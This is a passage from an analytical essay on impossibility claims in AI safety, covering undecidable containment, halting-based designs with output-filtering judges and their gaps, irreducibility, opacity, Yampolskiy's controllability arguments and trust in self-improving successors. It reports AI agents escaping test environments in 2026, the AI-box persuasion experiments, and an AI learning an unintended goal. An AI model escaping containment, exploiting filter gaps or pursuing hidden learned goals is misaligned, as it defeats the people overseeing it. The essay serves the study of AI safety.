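In 2024, an online group of mostly amateur researchers settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The machine that Alfonseca and colleagues mention was the champion. No general method exists, but the group dealt with the remaining machines by developing methods for particular types.

The comparison with superintelligence also depends on the assumption that bigger machines are harder to check. Busy beavers are hard because mathematicians look for the most extreme machine of each size. A million-line program that adds up a company's invoices has vastly more states than any of the busy beavers they study, but its programmers can usually be sure it will finish. Still, busy beavers are a good reason to doubt CSER's remark that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Very simple rules can unintentionally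 produce behaviour that is extremely hard to work out.

### Requiring AI systems to halt

Melo and colleagues take undecidability as a reason to restrict what people build. They accept that nobody can check whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, by which they mean that it does what its designers intended. They propose building AI from parts already proved safe, and requiring every system to reach a final state after a limited number of steps.

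An ordinary neural network meets the second requirement each time it produces an output, because it carries out a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, and then stops. If its input is always L bits long, one could in principle test all 2^L inputs and check each output, so the problem is decidable. In practice, there are far too many inputs to test. Even a prompt of 40 letters, with no spaces or punctuation, could be any of about 4 × 10⁵⁶ strings.

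The proposal therefore filters the AI's outputs through a second program, the judge, which replaces any output it rejects with a safe default. The warehouse owner could use a judge that accepts only temperature settings between 5°C and 20°C, and she would not need to know why her AI had output 40°C. This works only if the AI halts, because the judge needs a finished output to examine.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains how an agent can lose the guarantee of halting. A language model produces text piece by piece in a loop until it generates an end marker. It might never generate one, so developers set a maximum length. An agent puts the model inside another loop, in which it acts, observes the result and acts again. This outer loop may have no limit, even though each pass through it does.

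To restore the guarantee, they suggest a counter that eventually forces the agent into one of a small set of final states, which no input can make it leave. There might be about 32 of these, few enough for human specialists to examine each one. They also suggest making the penalty for running past the deadline larger than any reward the agent could earn. For checks by computer, they consider 2⁸⁰ possible states manageable and 2^1,000,000 unmanageable. The computer that would need 6 × 10⁶⁴ years for the 300-bit machine could go through 2⁸⁰ states in about two weeks.

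But Englert and colleagues had already shown that guaranteed halting isn't enough by itself. In their example, a robot guard has detained an engineer suspected of sabotaging the software for a railway switch. The robot must release her if the software will never send a train onto a track where people are working, and keep her in custody otherwise. She promises that the software always finishes in a time at most roughly proportional to the length of its input. Even if her promise is true, no algorithm can decide correctly for every such program.

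Suppose the software contains another program, B. When the software receives an input of n symbols, it runs B for n steps and then stops. If B finishes within those n steps, the software sends the train towards the workers. Every run is short, but if B ever finishes, a long enough input will cause an accident. To know whether such an input exists, the guard would have to solve the halting problem for B.

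Melo and colleagues write that if it is decidable whether an AI halts, its other properties are decidable too. The railway software is a counterexample unless its inputs are also limited in length. Melo and colleagues' own designs can meet this condition, since the networks take inputs of a fixed size and the counter limits how many they receive.

Halting doesn't make a system safe, as they acknowledge. The harmful program in the containment proof does its damage in finite time, and an agent that stops after an hour could already have started a fire or launched a second program that the counter doesn't cover. The filter has a similar gap if the judge looks at outputs one at a time. The judge might approve each of a hundred orders for heating oil that together would bankrupt the owner.

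Melo and colleagues regard writing the judge as the main difficulty in practice. A judge for room temperatures is easy to write, but a judge for an AI that gives medical advice or negotiates contracts would need to understand almost as much as the AI does. A limit on running time would make such a system easier to analyse, but someone would still have to work out what the judge should approve.

### What a program does and how it does it

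Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, questions whether Rice's theorem applies to containment. The theorem covers only traits that depend on what a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. It doesn't cover traits that depend on how a program is written or runs, such as its length or speed. Some of these traits are decidable and some aren't.

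| Question about any program | Does Rice's theorem cover it? | Can an algorithm always answer it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does any input make it output the letter X? | Yes | No |
| Is it more than 1,000 lines long? | No | Yes |
| Will it stop within a million steps on this input? | No | Yes, by running it for a million steps |
| Does any input make it reach line 50? | No | No |

Fox defines a contained machine as one that doesn't leak dangerous information, either in its output or while it is working. A program could write a secret in its memory, erase it, and then give a harmless answer. Its output would be the same as that of a program that never wrote the secret, but somebody watching its memory could read the secret before it was erased. Containment therefore depends partly on how a program works, and Fox concludes that the question of whether containment is decidable remains open.

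Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't settle the question for this definition, but Alfonseca and colleagues' main proof didn't use it, and their method seems to work here too. Suppose a program runs an arbitrary computation and then prints a secret. If the computation can run without revealing any secrets, the program leaks one only if the computation stops. A perfect test for containment, even in Fox's sense, would therefore solve the halting problem.

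Fox's objection works better against another of their claims, that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. They reasoned that Rice's theorem covers the property of being superintelligent. Fox replies that intelligence depends partly on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have been less inclined to call it intelligent, however good the answers were. If speed is part of the definition, Rice's theorem doesn't apply, and nobody can say whether intelligence is decidable until someone defines it more precisely.

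People rarely recognise intelligence with an algorithm that works for all possible programs. For example, they learned that Deep Blue was good at chess by watching it play.

### Computational irreducibility

Yampolskiy also cites computational irreducibility, another idea from the theory of computation, in support of unpredictability. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, uses the term for processes that have no shortcut for working out what they will do. To find the state of such a process after a million steps, one has to go through all million steps.

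By contrast, the position of a clock's hour hand is reducible. A million divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 4, so anyone can work out that in a million hours the hand will be four hours ahead of where it is now.

Computational irreducibility is a different limit from undecidability. The state of an irreducible process after a million steps is decidable, because one can run the process and look, but predicting that state may take as long as the process itself. Yampolskiy describes Wolfram's principle as the claim that people can't predict the complex behaviour of programs without running them. For most of the systems Wolfram studied, however, irreducibility was a hypothesis based on experiments, which he had not proved.

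Those systems were cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white, that all update together at each step. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and each pattern can lead to black or white, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Some rules produce plain stripes, while others produce patterns that look random.

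In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether such systems become easier to predict if one ignores the details. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a new rule that correctly predicted the blocks. They found one for 240 of the 256 original rules.

Rule 146, for example, produces a complicated pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and called a block black only if all three cells were black. Three steps of the original system then corresponded to one step of a very simple rule, in which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours were black. A black stretch therefore loses one block from each end at every step of the simple rule. Without running the system, anyone can work out that a stretch of 101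 blocks will be gone after 51 of these steps.

However, nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. As far as Israeli and Goldenfeld knew, rule 110, which can carry out any computation, was the only one of the 256 rules that had been proved irreducible. They did find a way to predict rule 110, but the prediction was trivial: the pattern white, black, white, black, white never appears after the start.

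Israeli and Goldenfeld also constructed a less trivial case. Each cell contains a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow a simple rule, so the system as a whole is irreducible but the digits are predictable. This proves that irreducibility doesn't rule out useful predictions. It doesn't show how often natural systems, or AI systems, can be divided this way. They also couldn't say whether the 16 rules on which their method failed were unpredictable at every level or only needed more computing power.

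Many questions about an AI are coarse, such as whether the warehouse stays warm and the bill falls. But coarse predictions leave out small events. In rule 146, the blocks give no information about a single black cell. Similarly, an accurate forecast of the monthly bill wouldn't show that the AI switches off the sprinkler pumps one night.

### Escapes from test environments

Fox also cites experiments as a reason to expect containment to be undecidable. In 2002, Yudkowsky played an AI trying to persuade a human "gatekeeper" to let it out, using only a text chat. He succeeded in three of five attempts. This is some evidence that containment is weak when it relies on a person who can release the AI. But it doesn't show that containment is undecidable, because the experiments tested whether people can resist persuasion, not what algorithms can compute.

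In 2026, AI agents at more than one company got out of their test environments and reached outside systems. Faulty set-ups of this kind neither confirm nor refute the theorem. An agent can escape through an internet connection that developers meant to block, and developers can close that connection, whether or not a perfect harm-checker is possible. The theorem would still be true if every agent had stayed inside, because it is consistent with containing any number of particular systems.

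The incidents are more relevant to the opening scenario of Alfonseca and colleagues, a best case assumed for the sake of argument, in which testers have already isolated the superintelligence perfectly and only have to decide whether to release it. Developers who can't yet rely on their isolation have a more basic problem, because an agent may reach the outside world before anybody has decided whether to let it out.

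## How the claims differ and which follow from which

Yampolskiy treats unpredictability, unknowability and cognitive uncontainability as names for one claim, but the texts he cites for them are about different things. A proof of one therefore doesn't necessarily prove the others. For example, an argument about predicting a smarter agent's decisions does not by itself show that nobody can know what will follow the arrival of superintelligence.

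Vinge was writing about the future as a whole. Michael Nielsen, in a reply that Yampolskiy quotes, took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", which may have encouraged others to equate the two terms. But Nielsen was asking whether the future would be unpredictable, not whether a system's actions would be.

A person can predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it, and the reverse is also possible. A beginner playing Deep Blue can't predict its moves but can expect to lose. In the 1930s, people could have predicted that factories would go on filling refrigerators with CFCs, but nobody knew that the gases would damage the ozone layer.

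Taken literally, unknowability entails unpredictability, because a superintelligence's actions are part of what follows its arrival. Vinge's milder claim, that progress will become less understandable, doesn't entail unpredictability.

Cognitive uncontainability is a separate claim, and sources disagree about how it relates to Vingean unpredictability. Yudkowsky treats Vingean unpredictability as one type of uncontainability, in which an agent is uncontainable because it is smarter than the observer. He calls this the classic case but allows for others, such as a less competent AI that searches among unfamiliar strategies. LessWrong's page on Vingean uncertainty instead describes Vingean unpredictability as "one of the core reasons" to expect uncontainability. Neither source uses the two terms as synonyms.

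Yampolskiy quotes both the passage about less competent AIs and the remark that people are not "epistemically helpless" about smarter minds, but he doesn't discuss how either fits with treating the three terms as one.

Unpredictability concerns which of its options an agent will choose, while uncontainability concerns the full range of those options. A machine that plays rock-paper-scissors at random has only three options, so anyone can hold them all in mind, but nobody can guess its choice more than about a third of the time. A locksmith may know dozens of ways into a building that its owner has never heard of, but if she has the key, the owner can predict that she will use it.

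### Prediction and explanation

Suppose the warehouse owner runs a copy of her AI on tomorrow's electricity prices and expected sensor readings, and the copy turns off a chiller at 3 a.m. If the readings are right and the AI doesn't rely on chance, she knows the real one will turn it off too, but she has no idea why. So a decision could be unexplainable and incomprehensible but still predictable.

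Even without a machine, people can predict things they can't explain. Babylonian astronomers noticed that lunar eclipses repeat in a cycle of about 18 years and 11 days, and used the cycle to forecast eclipses, apparently without knowing that the Earth's shadow caused them. This example avoids a possible objection to the copy, which is that Yampolskiy's proof covers only unaided people.

Chess has examples of the opposite, such as the smothered mate, a well-known pattern in which a queen sacrifice forces checkmate. White moves the queen next to the black king, where a rook can take it. The king can't take it because a white knight guards the square, so the rook has to. The rook now fills the square the king needed to escape, and the knight gives checkmate. Many beginners would never think of this sacrifice, but they can follow the explanation in a minute.

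Unpredictability therefore doesn't entail unexplainability or incomprehensibility, and neither of those entails unpredictability. Yampolskiy agrees that they are different, but doesn't argue for it.

Incomprehensibility entails unexplainability. If no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of a decision, then no explanation of it is both fully accurate and comprehensible to humans.

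Whether the reverse holds depends on what "comprehensible" means. If it means that at least one human could completely understand the explanation, the two claims are equivalent. If it means that the person who asked could understand it, unexplainability is the weaker claim. For example, a statistician might be able to follow an accurate explanation of a loan decision when the applicant couldn't. The decision would then be unexplainable to the applicant but not incomprehensible in Yampolskiy's sense.

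### Recognising a plan and understanding it

Strong uncontainability doesn't entail incomprehensibility. An 11th-century householder wouldn't recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a way to cool her house, but a good teacher could explain it to her.

According to LessWrong's page on strong uncontainability, an observer who hears the exact strategy wouldn't expect it to work "without being told further background facts". Under this definition, those facts could be enough for the observer to see that it would work. The page lists a separate, unanswered question: whether a superintelligence will have powers that people couldn't understand even after seeing them used, as a chimpanzee couldn't understand an air conditioner.

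That question also excludes a "trivial sense" in which people could understand anything, by using written rules to simulate a mind that understands it. The clerk who works out a reply in Japanese without knowing the language does something similar.

It also seems possible to recognise a winning strategy without understanding it. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play for all of the more than 400 trillion chess positions with seven pieces or fewer. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves. A player who looks up such a position can be sure that a particular move wins, and she knows every rule, but even strong players can't see the purpose of most of the moves along the way. People may find simpler descriptions of these endings, so this doesn't prove that nobody could ever learn to see it. But being able to tell that a plan will work doesn't guarantee that anyone can explain why.

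### Holding strategies in mind and preventing harm

The novice in Yudkowsky's chess example can't foresee the program's strategies, but she can be sure it won't hurt her just by knowing that it has no arms.

Cognitive uncontainability in one domain doesn't entail uncontainability, the claim that people can't reliably prevent harm. Cognitive uncontainability in the real world would be much more worrying, and Yudkowsky calls it one of the most critical properties an advanced agent could have.

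Physical containment might produce cognitive containment by reducing an agent's options. LessWrong's page leaves open whether people could restrict an AI's inputs and outputs so severely that it couldn't exploit human psychology, and its remaining options would be too few and too simple to include anything interesting. It also leaves open whether the highest reasonable confidence in such a sandbox would be closer to 20% or 80%.

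But knowing all of an agent's options doesn't give people the power to stop it. A village may know that an army can arrive only by the valley road and still be too weak to keep it out.

Unpredictability doesn't entail uncontainability either. The mechanical cut-off on the warehouse boiler works at 20°C whether or not the owner can predict what the AI will tell the boiler to do. But the cut-off prevents harm without recognising the AI's intent, so it isn't a counterexample to uncontainability as Brcic and Yampolskiy define it.

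### One decision and the whole policy

The explanation of the smothered mate is complete, but we can infer very little from it about how the same program would open its next game. To predict that, we would need an account of the program's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation.

Explaining a single decision can still give some power to predict others. Suppose a bank's form has a hundred yes/no questions, and the AI approves a loan because two of the answers guarantee approval whatever the other 98 are. The bank can then predict the decision for one in four of all possible forms. If it takes at least 51 of the answers to guarantee approval, the explanation covers only about one in two quadrillion (2⁵¹) possible forms. It is still accurate, but almost useless for predicting other decisions.

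An accurate and comprehensible account of a system's whole policy should allow complete prediction, but only if the person using it knows the present situation and the system doesn't rely on chance. She can then find the situation in the account and read off the action. For the random rock-paper-scissors machine, a perfect account of the policy is "one in three for each", which doesn't help her predict the next round.

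But the inference can fail even when both conditions are met. Suppose a program plays chess perfectly by searching every possible continuation. It plays the alphabetically first move that forces a win or, if there is none, the first that forces a draw. If every move loses, it plays the first legal one. This description is completely accurate, it determines every move, and anyone who knows the rules of chess can understand it.

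Nobody could use it to predict the program's first move. There are roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions, and a computer that went through a billion a second would need about 10²⁸ years to visit them all.

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) explains that a prediction, unlike a deduction, has to be ready before the event. A weather model that took more than a century to run would be useless for forecasting, even if its results were correct. Similarly, the rule for perfect chess lets people deduce the move in principle, but not in time to predict it.

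For positions with seven pieces or fewer, anyone with the table and a computer can instead look up the winning moves almost instantly, and the alphabetical rule then determines which one the program will play. The table is no more accurate than the short paragraph, and nobody could read all of it, but it is much faster to use. An account can therefore be easy to understand but too slow for prediction, while a faster one is too large to understand.

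If Yampolskiy's proof works, it does limit explanation of this kind. Suppose a superintelligence doesn't rely on chance and people know its inputs. If unaided people can't predict all its decisions in time, then no account of its whole policy can be accurate, comprehensible and quick enough for them to apply. But unexplainability is about particular decisions, and each of those might still have a short explanation after it is made.

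### Essential epistemic opacity

Humphreys described a limit on understanding computer simulations that is much like the ones Yampolskiy claims for AI. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a particular time if she doesn't know everything about it that is relevant to knowing whether its result is justified. Humphreys calls it *essentially* epistemically opaque if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of it. He thought most simulations were essentially opaque to people, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice.

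The definition always refers to a particular kind of knower. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), which applies the definition to AI, stresses that a system is opaque only to someone, not in itself.

It also depends on what "impossible" means. *Grounds for trust* (2019) points out that a person surveying every step of a computation involves no logical contradiction, so the impossibility has to be practical. Humphreys himself treats it as practical. Another philosopher had suggested that people could in principle work out any simulation without a computer, and Humphreys calls this a "philosophical fantasy". His objection directly answers the idea of predicting Deep Blue with a pencil. It also makes essential opacity a practical limit, like the combination lock's, despite the word "essential".

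Such limits can change. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that the same process may be more opaque to one person than another, or become less opaque to someone as she learns, although her nature may set a minimum. People might also be able to replace a process with a less opaque one. For example, Humphreys accepts that if mathematicians found an exact formula for something that now needs a simulation, the opacity would disappear. *Solving the Black Box Problem* similarly predicts that techniques for explaining AI systems will "reduce the scope of the impossible" without making every system transparent.

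Incomprehensibility is the closest of the AI claims to essential opacity, since both are about what people can't fully grasp because of the kind of minds they have. They differ mainly in that essential opacity covers only the *relevant* elements of a process, and which elements are relevant depends on the question. The bank's network as a whole may be essentially opaque to an applicant while the decision about her loan has a simple explanation.

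Access to every step isn't enough for understanding, either. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's example of a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

Opacity doesn't entail unpredictability, because someone could predict an opaque simulation's later states by running a second copy ahead of the first. The textbook *Computer simulations in science and engineering* (2019) comes close to linking the two when it says that someone who stopped a simulation and looked inside could neither reconstruct its earlier states nor predict its later ones. This may be true if all she can do is look.

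People can also know the outcome of an opaque process. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that people can establish trust in a method without understanding how it works, as Deep Blue's opponents learned to expect defeat. It also notes that some opacity comes from restricted access rather than complexity. If a company keeps its model secret, outsiders can't inspect it, but this has nothing to do with the limits of human minds.

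Neural networks may also be opaque because of how they represent things, not just because of how many steps they compute. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses this later idea of Humphreys's, which he called "representational opacity". In a 2017 paper, Ramón Alvarado and Humphreys wrote that some of these representations have features that match no familiar concept in language, and asked whether some might be "permanently unknowable". That would be much closer to Colin McGinn's cognitive closure than to the difficulty of following a long calculation. But they only raised the possibility, and an unfamiliar feature may just need a new word.

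An AI that is unpredictable, cognitively uncontainable or incomprehensible to one observer might not be so to a more capable one. The result about containment, however, doesn't depend on the observer. If no algorithm can correctly identify every harmful program, it makes no difference whether a person, a company or another superintelligence runs the algorithm. Charlesworth's theorem about self-comprehension also applies to every kind of agent.

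### Which claims have proofs

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility results into five groups, according to what makes the problem impossible:

- **Deduction:** a solution would lead to a contradiction.
- **Indistinguishability:** nobody can tell apart two situations that need different responses.
- **Induction:** the evidence is too limited to support a general conclusion.
- **Trade-offs:** people can't have all of several desirable things at once.
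- **Intractability:** a solution would take more resources than anyone has.

The groups help show what might change a result. A faster computer may solve a problem that was only intractable, but it can't remove a contradiction. More evidence may help with the inductive results, which include Brcic and Yampolskiy's theorem about an AI choosing a flattering explanation. They conclude that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security, which is a narrower claim than that security is impossible.

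Separately from these groups, they record whether each result has a proof. The table gives their verdict on each claim that has a proposed proof, and the argument behind it.

| Claim | Question | Kind of argument | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpredictability | What will it do? | Contradiction: anyone who could predict a smarter agent would be as smart | Proven, subject to the definition of "superhuman" |
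| Unexplainability | Why did it do that? | Conflict between accuracy and simplicity, and a comparison with file compression | Not proven |
| Incomprehensibility, as Yampolskiy defines it | Could we follow the reason? | Comparisons with unprovable statements, very long proofs and weaker machines | Not proven |
| Incomprehensibility, as Charlesworth defines it | Could an agent prove the truth about itself? | Contradiction from an agent reasoning about its own correctness | Proven |
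| Uncontainability | Can we stop it doing harm? | Contradiction: a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem | Proven |

Vinge and Yudkowsky didn't offer theorems for their claims. Vinge argued from the speed of technological change and from analogies with animals. Yudkowsky defined a property and gave examples, so whether a particular AI has it depends on that AI and its observers.

The proof about containment doesn't support the unproven claims, because a harm-checker can fail on a program that is completely comprehensible. In 1990, a schoolchild could have understood a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and does something harmful if it finds one, but no one could have been certain it was safe to run.

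## What the claims imply for making AI safe

Showing that people can't fully predict or explain an AI doesn't by itself show that they can't make it safe. Yampolskiy concludes at the end of his 2019 paper on unpredictability that AI will never be 100% safe. He adds that people can still aim for safer AI, because they can make some predictions about the systems they design.

If people can't predict what a system will do, that doesn't by itself mean they can't be certain it is safe. They only have to know that nothing it does will cause serious harm. A mother who gives her toddler a box of large wooden blocks can't predict what he will build, but she knows that he won't swallow one, whatever he does, because they are too big.

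Unpredictability is therefore a problem mainly when some of the actions available to a system could be harmful. An AI with wide powers would have many harmful options, so people would need a reason to believe it would avoid them. The proof that nobody can predict its exact actions doesn't rule out such a reason.

### Why Yampolskiy thinks safer AI is not enough

In his later paper on controllability, Yampolskiy still thinks safer AI is the best anyone can hope for. But he now writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's survival is at stake, and that safer AI isn't good enough for such risks.

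The paper concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. Yampolskiy chose this case because he thinks anyone who could control such a system could also control simpler ones, and because he expects people to face it eventually and get only one chance at it. But failing at the hardest case wouldn't show that the easier ones are hopeless. He leaves the easier cases for future work and accepts that some kinds of control may be possible in some situations.

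To illustrate the problem, he describes a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car under "explicit" control stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under "implicit" control it waits for a safe place. An "aligned" car guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop, while a car with "delegated" control takes him to the gym without being asked, because the exercise would do him good. As the car relies more on its own judgement, the passenger has less control.

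Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement offers both complete safety and complete control. He may be right, but most passengers would be happy with a self-driving car that, when told to stop, pulls over at the first safe place. He also notes that no AI can obey the order "Disobey!", since obeying it would mean disobeying it. This proves that no AI can follow every possible order, but a car that refuses a contradictory order doesn't endanger anyone.

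His other argument is about the burden of proof. He says computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, and that nobody has done this for controlling AI. But they often start without waiting for an answer. Engineers use programs that solve very large 3SAT problems, though nobody knows whether a quick method exists for every one. Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute.

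In the publisher's announcement of his 2024 book, Yampolskiy says that people shouldn't develop AI without proof that they can control it. He also says that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, and that this is much better than doing nothing. This second claim is hard to reconcile with the view that partial safety doesn't exist. Even if extinction is all or nothing, reducing its probability from 10% to 1% would be an enormous improvement.

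### Prediction as the most fundamental problem

In *Pessimism about AI Safety*, a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that prediction is the most fundamental problem in AI safety, more fundamental than alignment, the problem of giving AI the right values. People need to know what kinds of results an AI will tend to bring about before they can say that it is aligned.

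The essay argues that knowing the system's goals, as we do with a chess program that is trying to win, would solve the problem if engineers had built those goals in directly. Developers don't build modern AI that way. If a goal is just a summary of how the system behaves, people must predict the behaviour to know the goal. If the system learned its goal in training, people may be wrong about what it learned. For example, a robot that seems to have learned to find a red square in a maze might instead have learned to like red floors, and might start painting once somebody gives it red paint.

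This is a good account of why people can't take an AI's goals for granted. But "prediction" here means any method of telling whether the results will be acceptable. That requires much less than predicting exact actions, so Yampolskiy's proof doesn't rule it out.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore offer a separate argument:

1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty what it will decide before it has deliberated.
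2. If a simple procedure could establish that an AI was safe, a sufficiently intelligent AI could run it on itself. It would then know the results of some of its deliberations in advance.
3. No such procedure can therefore exist.

They admit that the first premise rests on intuition. The intuition is that deliberating means weighing reasons, and that there is no other way to get the result.

But some results are certain however the deliberation goes. A chess player who is about to think for ten minutes already knows that she won't move her rook diagonally. Likewise, if a safety procedure works by restricting an AI's options, the AI would not learn from it which of the remaining options it will choose. The argument is stronger when harmful options remain open and safety depends on predicting that the AI will reject them.

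Even then, the argument only rules out certainty. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that people can often predict their own decisions with high probability, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner, so the argument doesn't apply to probabilistic forecasts of safety.

They also object to those forecasts on the basis of the good regulator theorem of 1970, according to which a good controller must be a model of the system it controls. They take this to mean that the controller must have the same structure as the AI, which would make it just as complex and hard to trust. But the theorem allows much cruder models. A thermostat, for example, can control a house's temperature by reducing every possible state of the house to "too cold" or "warm enough".

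They also consider a checker that is more complex than the AI but not intelligent, and dismiss it as purely hypothetical. The tables of seven-piece chess endings are a real example, since they are far larger than any chess program and have no intelligence. But nobody knows how to build anything similar for the real world.

If prediction turns out to be impossible, the essay recommends that researchers work on preventing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of task) instead of making it safe. They would have to distinguish dangerous research from harmless research and find ways to stop the dangerous kind. For example, companies that rent out computing power could screen their customers' programs, as laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that their argument shouldn't discourage safety research in its current form.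 But they say that if the argument remains plausible under scrutiny, it is a decisive reason not to use such AI, even without a formal proof.

### Managing people nobody can predict

These arguments may also imply that things engineers already do are impossible. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this objection to the containment proof. They point out that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators.

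The same objection applies to unpredictability and unexplainability, because people can't fully predict or explain each other. A company can't be sure what its accountant will do, so it checks her references, limits the payments she can approve alone, and hires an auditor. If measures like these can manage the risks from people, perhaps they can also manage the risks from AI.

One reply is that people are roughly equal in ability. An auditor is about as clever as an accountant and knows most of the same tricks, whereas a superintelligence might use a trick that no auditor would recognise. Another reply is that human mistakes rarely cause irreversible harm to everyone. A fraud may ruin one company, but other companies will carry on and learn from it.

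The second reply is better. A large difference in ability isn't always dangerous. A two-year-old can't understand or control her parents, but she is usually safe because they care about her. However, she didn't have to establish that they care, and people have no comparable reason to assume that an AI would care about them. Yampolskiy uses a similar comparison to make a different point, that people looked after by a benevolent superintelligence would be like babies, safe but not in control. That objection concerns freedom and would apply even if the AI never harmed anyone.

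The law also manages some risks that nobody can predict. Yampolskiy quotes a legal writer, Bathaee, who warns that unpredictable AI will make it hard for the law to deter harm, and that users may injure others and be unable to pay. In English law, people who keep tigers are generally liable for any injury the animals cause, even if they were careful and couldn't have foreseen the attack, so they have a good reason to build a strong fence. This kind of liability doesn't solve Bathaee's second worry, because nobody could pay for a global catastrophe.

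### One chance in a million

100% safety may be the wrong standard for AI, since engineers don't guarantee that bridges or aircraft are completely safe either. The counterargument is that an AI could make so many decisions that small risks in each would add up.

Suppose each decision has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. Over a million decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. To bring this down to 1%, the risk per decision would have to be about one in 100 million. For a billion decisions, it would have to be about one in 100 billion.

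The result depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-a-million chance that the AI has a hidden flaw that would make every decision disastrous. The risk of disaster is then one in a million for each decision and also for all million together. At the other extreme, if exactly one of the million decisions is disastrous and nobody knows which, disaster is certain. People can therefore infer very little about the total risk from the risk of a single decision unless they also know how the failures are related.

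The risk per decision could also fall over time. If the AI makes 100,000 independent decisions a year, and each has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of a disaster is about 63% after ten years and 99% after 46. But if the risk per decision halves every year, the chance of a disaster ever happening is about 18%. Accumulated error makes disaster almost inevitable only if the error rate doesn't fall fast enough.

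Aviation shows how people can bring such a rate down. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year and a few end in fatal crashes, but investigators study each crash and help prevent the next. This method doesn't work for a disaster that leaves no one to investigate it, which is why Yampolskiy's point about having only one chance matters. However, he also says people may get several attempts at easier control problems. They could learn from the attempts that fail, as long as weaker systems fail in similar ways to stronger ones.

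Alfonseca and colleagues conceded that the error rate of a harm-checker might be arbitrarily small. If people could choose any rate they liked, accumulated error wouldn't be much of a problem. The difficulty is showing that a particular system has an error rate of one in 100 billion, which a few million tests can't do.

### Trusting a smarter successor

Where testing isn't enough, people might look for a reason to trust everything a design could do. An AI that builds a smarter successor needs the same kind of reason to trust its successor's design. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call this kind of reasoning about a successor Vingean reflection. By Vinge's principle, the AI has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

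Arbital expresses the solution in terms of logic. The successor's actions should appear only inside "quantifiers", phrases such as "for every action". For example, the parent might know that for every action the successor takes, it will first have proved the action safe. The parent can know this without knowing any of the actions, just as the toddler's mother knows he won't swallow a block.

The parent must also believe that whatever its successor proves is true. Soares and Fallenstein explain that an agent using formal logic can't safely reach this belief by arguing that its own reasoning is sound and its successor reasons the same way. They call this problem the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

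Löb's theorem applies to the same kinds of formal system as Gödel's. If such a system can prove that a particular statement is true if it has a proof, then the system can also prove the statement itself. Suppose an AI trusted all of its own proofs. It could then prove that if it has a proof of 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5. By Löb's theorem, it could also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The same reasoning works for any statement, so the AI could prove that a dangerous successor is safe.

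One way around this is for the parent to trust only successors that use a weaker set of axioms. Suppose the parent starts with ten extra axioms, added one at a time, each an assumption that the system up to that point is sound. It can approve a successor with nine, which can approve one with eight, but after ten generations no extra axioms are left.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports two ways for each agent in an endless series to justify activating the next without ever falling below a chosen level of logical strength. It adds that the problem is much easier if the successor can think but not act. For an AI that rewrites itself, that could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change.

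Trusting a successor without a good reason causes the opposite problem. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each morning it assumes that its future self will press the button, so it never does. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the procrastination paradox. By then, researchers had results only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any option above a certain standard instead of seeking the best one.

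Work since then has also been mostly theoretical. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two that remain consistent. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies computability theory to an agent that must verify a change to itself before making it. It also shows that an agent's true performance can decline even if its goals never change, because its real objective differs from the proxy used to measure it.

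Other researchers study trust based on less than proof. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, Demski uses logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second.

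None of this has produced a method for deciding whether to trust a modern neural network. It's also unclear how much the Löbian obstacle matters in practice. Mathematicians can't prove from the axioms of arithmetic that those axioms are consistent, but they trust the axioms anyway because they are plausible and have worked for a long time. However, Soares and Fallenstein point out that many of the same obstacles appear in early probabilistic logics, so giving up certainty doesn't automatically remove them.

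### Guarantees about a model of the world

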